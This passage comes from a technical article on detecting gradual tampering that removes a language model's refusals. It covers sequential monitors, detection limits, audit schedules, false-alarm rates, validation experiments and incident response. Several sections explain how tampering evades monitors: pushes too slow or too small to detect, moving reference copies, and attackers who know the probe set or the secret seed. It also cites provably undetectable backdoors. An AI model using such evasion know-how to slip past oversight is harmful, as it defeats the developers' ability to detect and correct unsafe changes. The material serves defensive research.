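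To look for hidden data, a trusted server repeats each request with the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. Any token that differs is a mismatch. Rounding differences also cause mismatches in 41% to 87% of clean answers, depending on the model. These occur mainly where two tokens were almost tied. The study therefore defines seven events, each requiring a mismatch where the gap between the top two tokens was at least a certain size.

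For each event, the monitor first finds a cautious upper limit q on how often it happens in clean answers. After every new answer, it multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The number λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts, and it can depend only on earlier answers. Suppose q is 5% and λ is 4. An event then multiplies the evidence by 4.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. In clean answers these average out to 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1. If hidden data raised the rate of events to 25%, the evidence would typically reach 200 after about 24 answers.

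The monitor averages the evidence from the seven events and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, allowing for errors in estimating q. In the easier of two settings, the monitor detected the attack in all 1,000 test series on each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An existing rule that judges single tokens missed this attack in every series and raised a false alarm in every clean one. However, the 1,000 series for each model reused the same 250 answers, so they provide less evidence about performance on new data than 1,000 independent series would.

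In the harder setting, the monitor often failed to detect a better-informed attacker within 250 answers, including in nearly every series on two of the models. The guarantee covers false alarms, not whether the monitor will detect an attack.

The guarantee also requires clean answers to behave as they did during calibration. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues assume that the model, hardware, software and mix of requests stay the same throughout. This assumption is harder to meet when defending against tampering, because every authorised update changes the model. The defender would have to define an event to check for in each update, such as an unusually large movement in a harmful direction, and show that its rate stays stable across different kinds of legitimate training.

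Clean updates are also much scarcer than clean answers. Suppose a defender has 20 clean updates and the chosen event happened in none of them. Using the same kind of upper limit, with a 0.5% chance of being too low, q would still be 23%. With 125 clean updates, it would be about 4%. A high q lets the attacker cause more events before the evidence grows, though it doesn't make false alarms more likely.

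### When the tampering starts late

An e-process that starts on the first day may lose much of its evidence during a long clean period before an attack. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every time step and adding up all the evidence. If Eₜ is the factor for reading t, the total follows a simple rule:

Mₜ = Eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1).

The added 1 is the starting value of the new e-process. A version closer to the CUSUM replaces Mₜ₋₁ + 1 with the larger of Mₜ₋₁ and 1, so past clean readings can never leave the next update with less evidence than a fresh start would.

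This again limits the average rate of false alarms, rather than the chance of ever having one. In clean data, the expected total at the time of an alarm can't exceed the expected number of readings so far, because each reading adds only one new e-process with an expected value of at most 1. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 readings. Unlike Siegmund's formula, this argument doesn't require the readings to be normally distributed or independent.

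Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the point difference between the Cleveland Cavaliers and their opponents in basketball games. They assumed only that the difference never exceeded 80 points and that the team's average was at most −1 before the change. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, the method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. The method would also suit a model's refusal rate, because that rate always lies between 0% and 100%.

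The false-alarm guarantee holds even if an attacker watches the readings and chooses when to begin tampering. The results on how quickly the method detects a change, however, assume that the readings after the change are independent of those before it. An attacker who adapts to the monitor could violate that assumption.

The defender still has to state what counts as normal, such as a refusal rate of at least 95%. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) presents a method for cases where normal and changed behaviour can come from the same range of possibilities. This could help a defender who wants to detect a change in the refusal rate but doesn't know the exact starting rate. However, legitimate updates also change a model's behaviour, so an alarm from this method would be weaker evidence of tampering.

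### How long detection takes

No way of adding up the readings removes the basic difficulty of detecting a weak push in noisy data. If each update adds a push μ and random movement of typical size σ, then after T updates the push has grown to μT and the random movement to about σ√T. Their ratio is μ√T/σ, so the time needed to reach any given level of evidence grows as

σ²/μ².

Nagaraj uses this standard rule to show the limits of monitoring. Doubling the noise quadruples the detection time, as does halving the push. The accumulated push reaches three times the accumulated noise after 36 updates if the push per update is half a standard deviation of the noise, and after 900 if it is a tenth. Saving checkpoints more often within the same training doesn't help, because it divides the push and the noise into smaller pieces without changing their totals. The defender should treat an unexplained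 rise in noise as a warning sign, since it makes any hidden push harder to detect.

Slowing down also helps an attacker who needs a fixed total change. Suppose the attack requires a total push of 20 standard deviations of the noise in a single update. Spread over 25 updates, the push is 4 times the accumulated noise, but over 400 updates it only equals the noise. A monitor of the weights may therefore miss a slow enough attack even if it combines the readings perfectly.

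Tests of answers suffer less from this weakness because much of their noise comes from random sampling, which the defender can reduce at any time by asking more questions. If refusals have fallen by 10 percentage points since the reference copy, a large enough test will detect the drop, whether it took 25 updates or 400. Monitoring the weights may give an earlier warning, but the defender also needs to test the answers regularly against the reference copy's, because these tests measure the accumulated damage directly.

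### The detection floor

Every such test has a smallest difference it can distinguish from noise. Nagaraj proves that some weight changes fall below this limit, however small it is. The anchored KL divergence on the probe set is zero when the weights match the reference copy and varies smoothly as they move away from it, so the test misses any small enough change, in any direction.

The theorem doesn't give the size of this region. Nagaraj simulated changes to the 24-weight classifier in 20 directions to which its answers were not especially sensitive, with the detection threshold set at a divergence of 0.001. All 20 changes of length 0.01 went undetected, while all those of length 0.05 were detected. The square law implies that the edge of the region was at a length of about 0.03. A classifier this small can't show how large the region would be in a language model.

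Nagaraj also defines a maximum undetectable change as the length of the longest weight change that stays below the threshold. This measure is less useful than it sounds because that length has no limit. Some weight changes, such as adding the same amount to all of the classifier's output scores, never affect its answers. The result does correctly show that sufficiently small changes always escape detection.

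The theorem also doesn't show whether an undetectable change can do harm. A change that barely affects the answers to a good probe set may be harmless, or it may mainly affect requests that the probe set doesn't cover. A more sensitive test on the same probes wouldn't solve that problem.

An anchored comparison measures the total change from a fixed reference copy, so small changes can't add up without limit on the probe set before the test detects them. Replacing the reference copy removes this protection. Suppose the defender adopts a new reference each month, and each month the model moves in the same direction by just less than the test can detect. After 12 months, the model has moved 12 times as far as in one month. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the model's divergence from the original is about 144 times the detection threshold. A comparison with the original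 reference copy would immediately reveal this.

### How often to audit

Because monitoring can miss a slow push, Nagaraj recommends combining it with periodic audits that inspect the weights directly. The suggested interval is

longest time between audits = tolerated change / assumed drift rate.

If the defender can tolerate a total push of 15 standard deviations and assumes a hidden push of at most 0.5 per update, it needs to audit the model at least every 30 updates. Nagaraj presents combining monitoring with audits as a design recommendation, not a theorem. The formula simply adds up the hidden pushes, and it cautiously assumes that they all go in the same direction. Its weak point is the drift rate, which the defender has to estimate or assume. If the true rate is twice as high, the total push will be twice the tolerated amount by the time of the audit.

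The defender can use the monitor's detection times to choose that rate. With the CUSUM in the worked example, a push of 1 standard deviation per update triggers an alarm after about 11 updates on average, long before an audit at 30. A push of 0.5 takes about 29, so the audit would often come first. Audits are needed mainly for pushes too slow for the monitor to catch, so the rate in the formula should be the fastest push that the monitor could easily miss for a whole interval.

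An audit limits the damage only if it can recognise a harmful change among the legitimate ones. The auditor should compare the weights with the original reference copy, not the version from the last audit, and repeat the full tests of the model's answers with many more questions than the routine checks use. Otherwise the audit could miss the same slow push that the monitor missed, and each approval would give the attacker a new starting point.

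## Setting the alarm, testing the monitor and responding

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms, because clean updates are common and tampering is presumably rare. Before relying on a monitor, the defender has to measure how often it is wrong on the kind of updates they make, test it against planted tampering, and decide how to respond to an alarm.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose that one update in 1,000 contains tampering and the monitor detects 95% of those. Out of 100,000 updates, 100 contain tampering and the monitor catches 95. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean updates, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it flags about 100 clean updates, and about half of its alarms are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

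πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of updates that contain tampering, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described this problem for software that detects computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his argument and finds that most machine-learning detectors still have false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

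The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the number of updates. At a rate of 1%, a developer that makes 200 updates a year would get two false alarms and could investigate both thoroughly. A fine-tuning service that trains 10,000 customer models a month would get about 100 a month. The tampering rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows how common tampering is.

### What a published rate covers

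A detector from the University of Kansas is as accurate as a defender would want, but it was tested on a very different problem. In *WIP*, a working draft, Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) tested it on FaceNet, a face-recognition network used to check whether two photographs show the same person. The attack, called Weight Surgery, edits only the network's last layer. It either "merges" two people, so that the network matches a photograph of one to a photograph of the other, or "shatters" a person, so that the network no longer matches two photographs of them.

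The detector compares the last layer's result for a pair of photographs with the result an earlier layer would give. A large difference suggests tampering. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 95.6% of affected pairs across 1,000 networks with merged people, and 92.0% across another 1,000 with shattered people.

These rates are per pair of photographs, not per network or update. A border gate that compares 10,000 pairs a day would still get about ten false alarms. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs the earlier layers to be intact. Gradual distributed tampering can change every layer, which would leave none clean for comparison.

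Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested an AI agent that audits language models by reading the training data and questioning the model before and after fine-tuning. It detected 56.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were an attack, about 5% of the agent's alarms would be correct. But the 1% rate comes from auditing only five harmless models 20 times each, so it is weak evidence of how often the agent would flag other harmless models.

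### Building a benign baseline

The defender needs a benign baseline, a collection of clean updates that shows how much the monitor's readings vary when nothing is wrong. Runs that differ only in their random seed show the effect of chance. Legitimate updates also differ in their tasks, amounts of data and training methods, so the baseline has to include this variation too. It should also include repeated safety training. The 37 harmless edits in Hurtado's audit included no models trained to refuse more, so the audit's false-alarm rate of 11% on unfamiliar model families may understate the rate for a developer that makes such updates.

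*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* has one of the more careful baselines. Each of its 960 clean updates had its own seed and training data, and the number of general coding examples also varied. For the 320 plainest updates, the paper calculates with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was below 4.1%.

A defender needs many clean updates to show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low. If the monitor raises no false alarms on n independent clean updates, the defender can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean updates, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A defender with only 50 might fit a bell curve to the monitor's readings and calculate the threshold for the top 0.1%, but real data often depart from the curve at those extremes.

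Related runs count for less. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), which studies updates to network intrusion detectors, reports no harmful updates among 506 that its checks had let through. It declines to infer a general rate from this because many of the updates shared random seeds. A standard formula gives a sense of the loss. If n readings come in groups of m, and readings in the same group have a correlation r, they are worth about

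n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 audits of five harmless models would be worth about 10.

The defender should also set the alarm limit on one part of the baseline and measure its false-alarm rate on another, because a limit fitted to one set of updates will perform better on that set than on new ones. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 clean answers to choose which events to monitor and another 125 to estimate how often those events occur.

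Every baseline run should start from the reference copy and use data the defender trusts. If the baseline includes past updates from the production system that contain tampering, the monitor will treat that tampering as normal.

### When the alarm needs resetting

An alarm limit can become wrong when the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that read a model's activations and flag harmful requests. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst case, the probe flagged 15.12% of harmless requests after the update. Yet the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main tests. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so an update that raises every score equally leaves AUROC unchanged but can push many harmless requests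 over the fixed limit.

Rescoring a stored set of harmless requests and moving the limit returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine tests of the study's first phase. However, Shire and Kim found that with 1% of the stored requests corrupted, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful requests. So the defender should protect the stored set with a hash and check after every reset that the monitor still catches known harmful cases.

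Resetting the alarm limit is riskier for a monitor that looks for gradual tampering, because the drift in its readings may come from the tampering itself. If the defender resets the limit after every update, slow tampering will never trigger an alarm. It is safer to reset only when the training recipe or the type of model changes, using new clean runs from the reference copy. A reset is needed then because the old limit can flag clean updates. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, a script whose limit came from a model with 270 million weights flagged 17 of 27 clean updates to a model with a billion weights.

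### Why two alarms may count as one

A second detector can help confirm an alarm. The example with a 1% false-alarm rate had 95 real alarms and 999 false ones. Suppose the second detector also catches 95% of tampering and flags 6% of clean updates. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, 90 real alarms and 60 false ones remain, so 60% of the confirmed alarms are real.

Two detectors that use the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are often not independent. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, a language model and a script were given the same summaries of weight changes. Of the 960 clean updates, the language model wrongly flagged 12 and the script flagged 61. They shared eight false alarms, when independent errors would have produced about one. If a second detector repeated two-thirds of the first one's false alarms, 666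 would remain in the example, and only 12% of the confirmed alarms would be real.

Combining detectors that use different evidence can still improve detection. Hurtado combined a measure of activations with a measure of the weight change to distinguish 57 models with their refusals removed from 37 harmless edits. The combination had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for activations alone and 0.90 for weights alone. But both measures used the same reference copy, and both failed when that copy was compromised.

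To see how much a second detector adds, the defender should run both on the same clean updates and count how often they raise false alarms together. A correlation computed over both clean and tampered models would be misleading, since two good detectors will agree on the tampered ones. The simplest approach is to merge the detectors' readings into one score and calibrate it on the baseline, which accounts for the overlap automatically.

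### An experiment to validate the monitor

A benign baseline measures only false alarms, so the defender has to plant tampering of known strength to measure detection. Kaplan did this for a test of answers, using null tests and known doses, and the defender can use the same approach to test a monitor that follows a whole series of updates.

The tester would work on an isolated copy of a small model and mix a harmful change into a realistic series of legitimate updates. The total effect, such as a 10-point fall in the refusal rate, should stay the same while the way the change is divided varies. If M weights change over T updates and each has an average sensitivity g, the change to each weight per update is roughly

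s = E / (gMT),

where E is the total effect. Spreading the change over 100 equal clusters instead of one, and 200 updates instead of one, therefore makes each step 20,000 times smaller. The formula also means that the size of each step depends on the other choices. To vary it separately, the tester can change the share of weights altered within each cluster.

| What varies | Possible values |
|---|---|
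| Total fall in refusals | 2, 5 or 10 percentage points |
| Clusters changed | one, ten or all |
| Updates containing part of the change | 1, 10, 50 or 200 |
| Share of weights changed in each cluster | 1% or 100% |

This gives 72 combinations. The tester also needs many clean series of the same length, and some with random changes of the same size as the harmful ones, to check that the monitor responds to harm and not just to extra change in the weights. Because later training may undo or amplify the planted change, the tester should measure the fall in refusals at the end of each series instead of relying on the formula. Whoever sets the alarm shouldn't know which series contain tampering.

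For each combination, the tester should report the detection rate, the number of updates before the alarm, and how far refusals had fallen by then. The delay is misleading without the detection rate. In one of the harder settings studied by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, the median delay was 181 answers, but only 1.7% of the attacked series triggered an alarm.

Ten series per combination would show roughly where detection fails. The most important combinations need at least 59 each, because the monitor would have to catch all 59 to show, with 95% confidence, that it detects at least 95% of such series. Even ten per combination requires 720 series, or 144,000 updates if each series has 200. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* reports training and checking 1,520 updates to its smallest model in 38.5 hours on one workstation. At that speed, 144,000 updates would take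 about five months on one machine, or about a week on 20.

No published study appears to have done this for a language model. Bao and colleagues varied the strength of harmful training, but within single runs. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) has the closest design. It gradually distorted the sensor readings of simulated robots, testing 16 strengths of drift with 80 trials for each condition, and found that detection went from almost never to almost always over a narrow range of strengths. If weight tampering behaves similarly, a defender could learn most of what they need to know by testing a few well-chosen strengths.

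Hong also found that one type of simulated robot often fell over before any detector raised an alarm, so the damage at the time of the alarm matters as much as the delay. Every detector missed one form of unsteady drift at every strength, so the tester should plant unsteady pushes as well as steady ones.

### What the attacker knows

The results of such an experiment apply to an attacker who doesn't adapt to the monitor. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can be much harder to detect. Only attackers who knew the secret random seed often escaped Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor. Hurtado found that someone with full knowledge of the audit could train a model that passed it and still answered harmful requests. Six ordinary fine-tuning runs didn't produce this kind of evasion, which suggests that it takes deliberate effort.

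Probe sets need to stay secret because an attacker who knows the questions can preserve the model's behaviour on them while damaging it elsewhere. In the study by Shire and Kim, an attacker who knew the probe sometimes weakened the model's detection of one category of harmful requests without setting off either of two routine checks. A separate set of labelled harmful requests exposed every such case, but the researchers added this check only after seeing the attack succeed.

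The test questions become less secret with use, because they appear in logs and more people see them, so the defender should replace some of them regularly. The defender can still compare the model with the reference copy by running both on the new questions. Recording a hash of each new set before using it prevents anyone from choosing favourable questions afterwards. The staff who train the model shouldn't have access to the questions, and customers shouldn't receive detailed scores that would help them find the alarm limit.

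Keeping a monitor secret can't make it catch all tampering. Changes below its detection floor are too small for it to detect, and there is also a cryptographic limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test can detect. For some kinds of model, this holds even if the tester has full access to the weights and training data.

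This doesn't apply to every attack. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule the model learns only from the labels on poisoned training examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can recover that rule by repeating the attacker's training procedure. Finding those examples may be difficult, and the proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Neither result concerns a general loss of refusals, which needs no trigger.

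### Responding to an alarm

Since many alarms will be false, the first steps should take little effort and be reversible. The defender freezes all updates and copies the checkpoints, training data and logs to storage that the training staff can't alter. If tests already show that the model refuses far fewer of the requests it should refuse, the defender should put the reference copy back into service immediately and investigate the cause afterwards.

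The next step is to repeat the measurement with new questions and fresh samples of the model's answers, because rerunning the same test on the same evidence adds little. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, the language model gave the same verdict all 31 times it re-reviewed a page. Repetition helps more when each attempt can explore differently. Egler and colleagues gave the findings of ten separate audits to another agent for a final decision. With the detection threshold set to allow no false alarms on their five harmless models, this raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4%.

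If the problem is real, the defender can use binary search on the saved checkpoints to find where it began. Suppose the reference copy passes the test and the model fails it after 200 updates. The defender tests the checkpoint from update 100. If that checkpoint fails, the problem began in the first half, and otherwise in the second. Repeating this narrows 200 updates to one in at most eight tests. Each test needs enough questions to be reliable. If each had a 5% chance of error, about a third of eight-test searches would go wrong.

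This search works well when one update did most of the damage, but it can mislead when the damage is spread across many updates. Suppose refusals fell by 20 percentage points over 200 updates, by 0.1 points each time, and a checkpoint fails once the total fall reaches 10 points. The search will point to update 100, though it did no more harm than the others, and removing its effect would recover only 0.1 points. The defender can check for this by repeating the search with a different limit. If a single update caused the fall, the search would point to the same update under both limits. In this example, a limit of 5 points would lead to update 50 instead.

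When the harm is spread out, the defender should look for a pattern across groups of updates, such as those with the same approver, data supplier or training server. If each of 50 updates from one source moves the model half a standard deviation further than normal in a harmful direction, no single update stands out, but their average is 3.5 standard errors above normal. The defender has to allow for the number of groups compared, since one may look unusual by chance.

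Recomputing the suspect updates helps distinguish tampering from the benign erosion that ordinary training can cause. The defender starts from the reference copy, because later checkpoints may contain tampering, and repeats the approved updates in order with the recorded data and settings. This can take as much computation as the original training.

If the recomputed model keeps its refusals but the saved one has lost them, something outside the approved process probably changed the weights. The defender should repeat the recomputation if ordinary random variation could explain the difference. If the recomputed model loses its refusals too, the approved data or training method caused the loss. To test whether one suspect source was responsible, the defender can replace its data with comparable trusted data and recompute again.

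Even then, evidence of intent has to come from other facts, such as who chose the data and whether anyone altered the records. The agent that Egler and colleagues tested sometimes gave harmless jobs high risk scores for good reason. For example, one model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests.

Whatever the cause, the defender should check the reference copy's hash, repeat the safety tests on it, and then restore it. The defender should also revoke any access the attacker may have used. Giving the damaged model more safety training instead might bring back its refusals on the test questions but leave other harmful changes in place. After restoring the reference copy, the defender can repeat the updates that the investigation has cleared, comparing the model with the copy after each one. If the reference copy fails the tests, either the tests are faulty or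 the tampering is older than the copy, and the defender has to find an earlier copy to trust.
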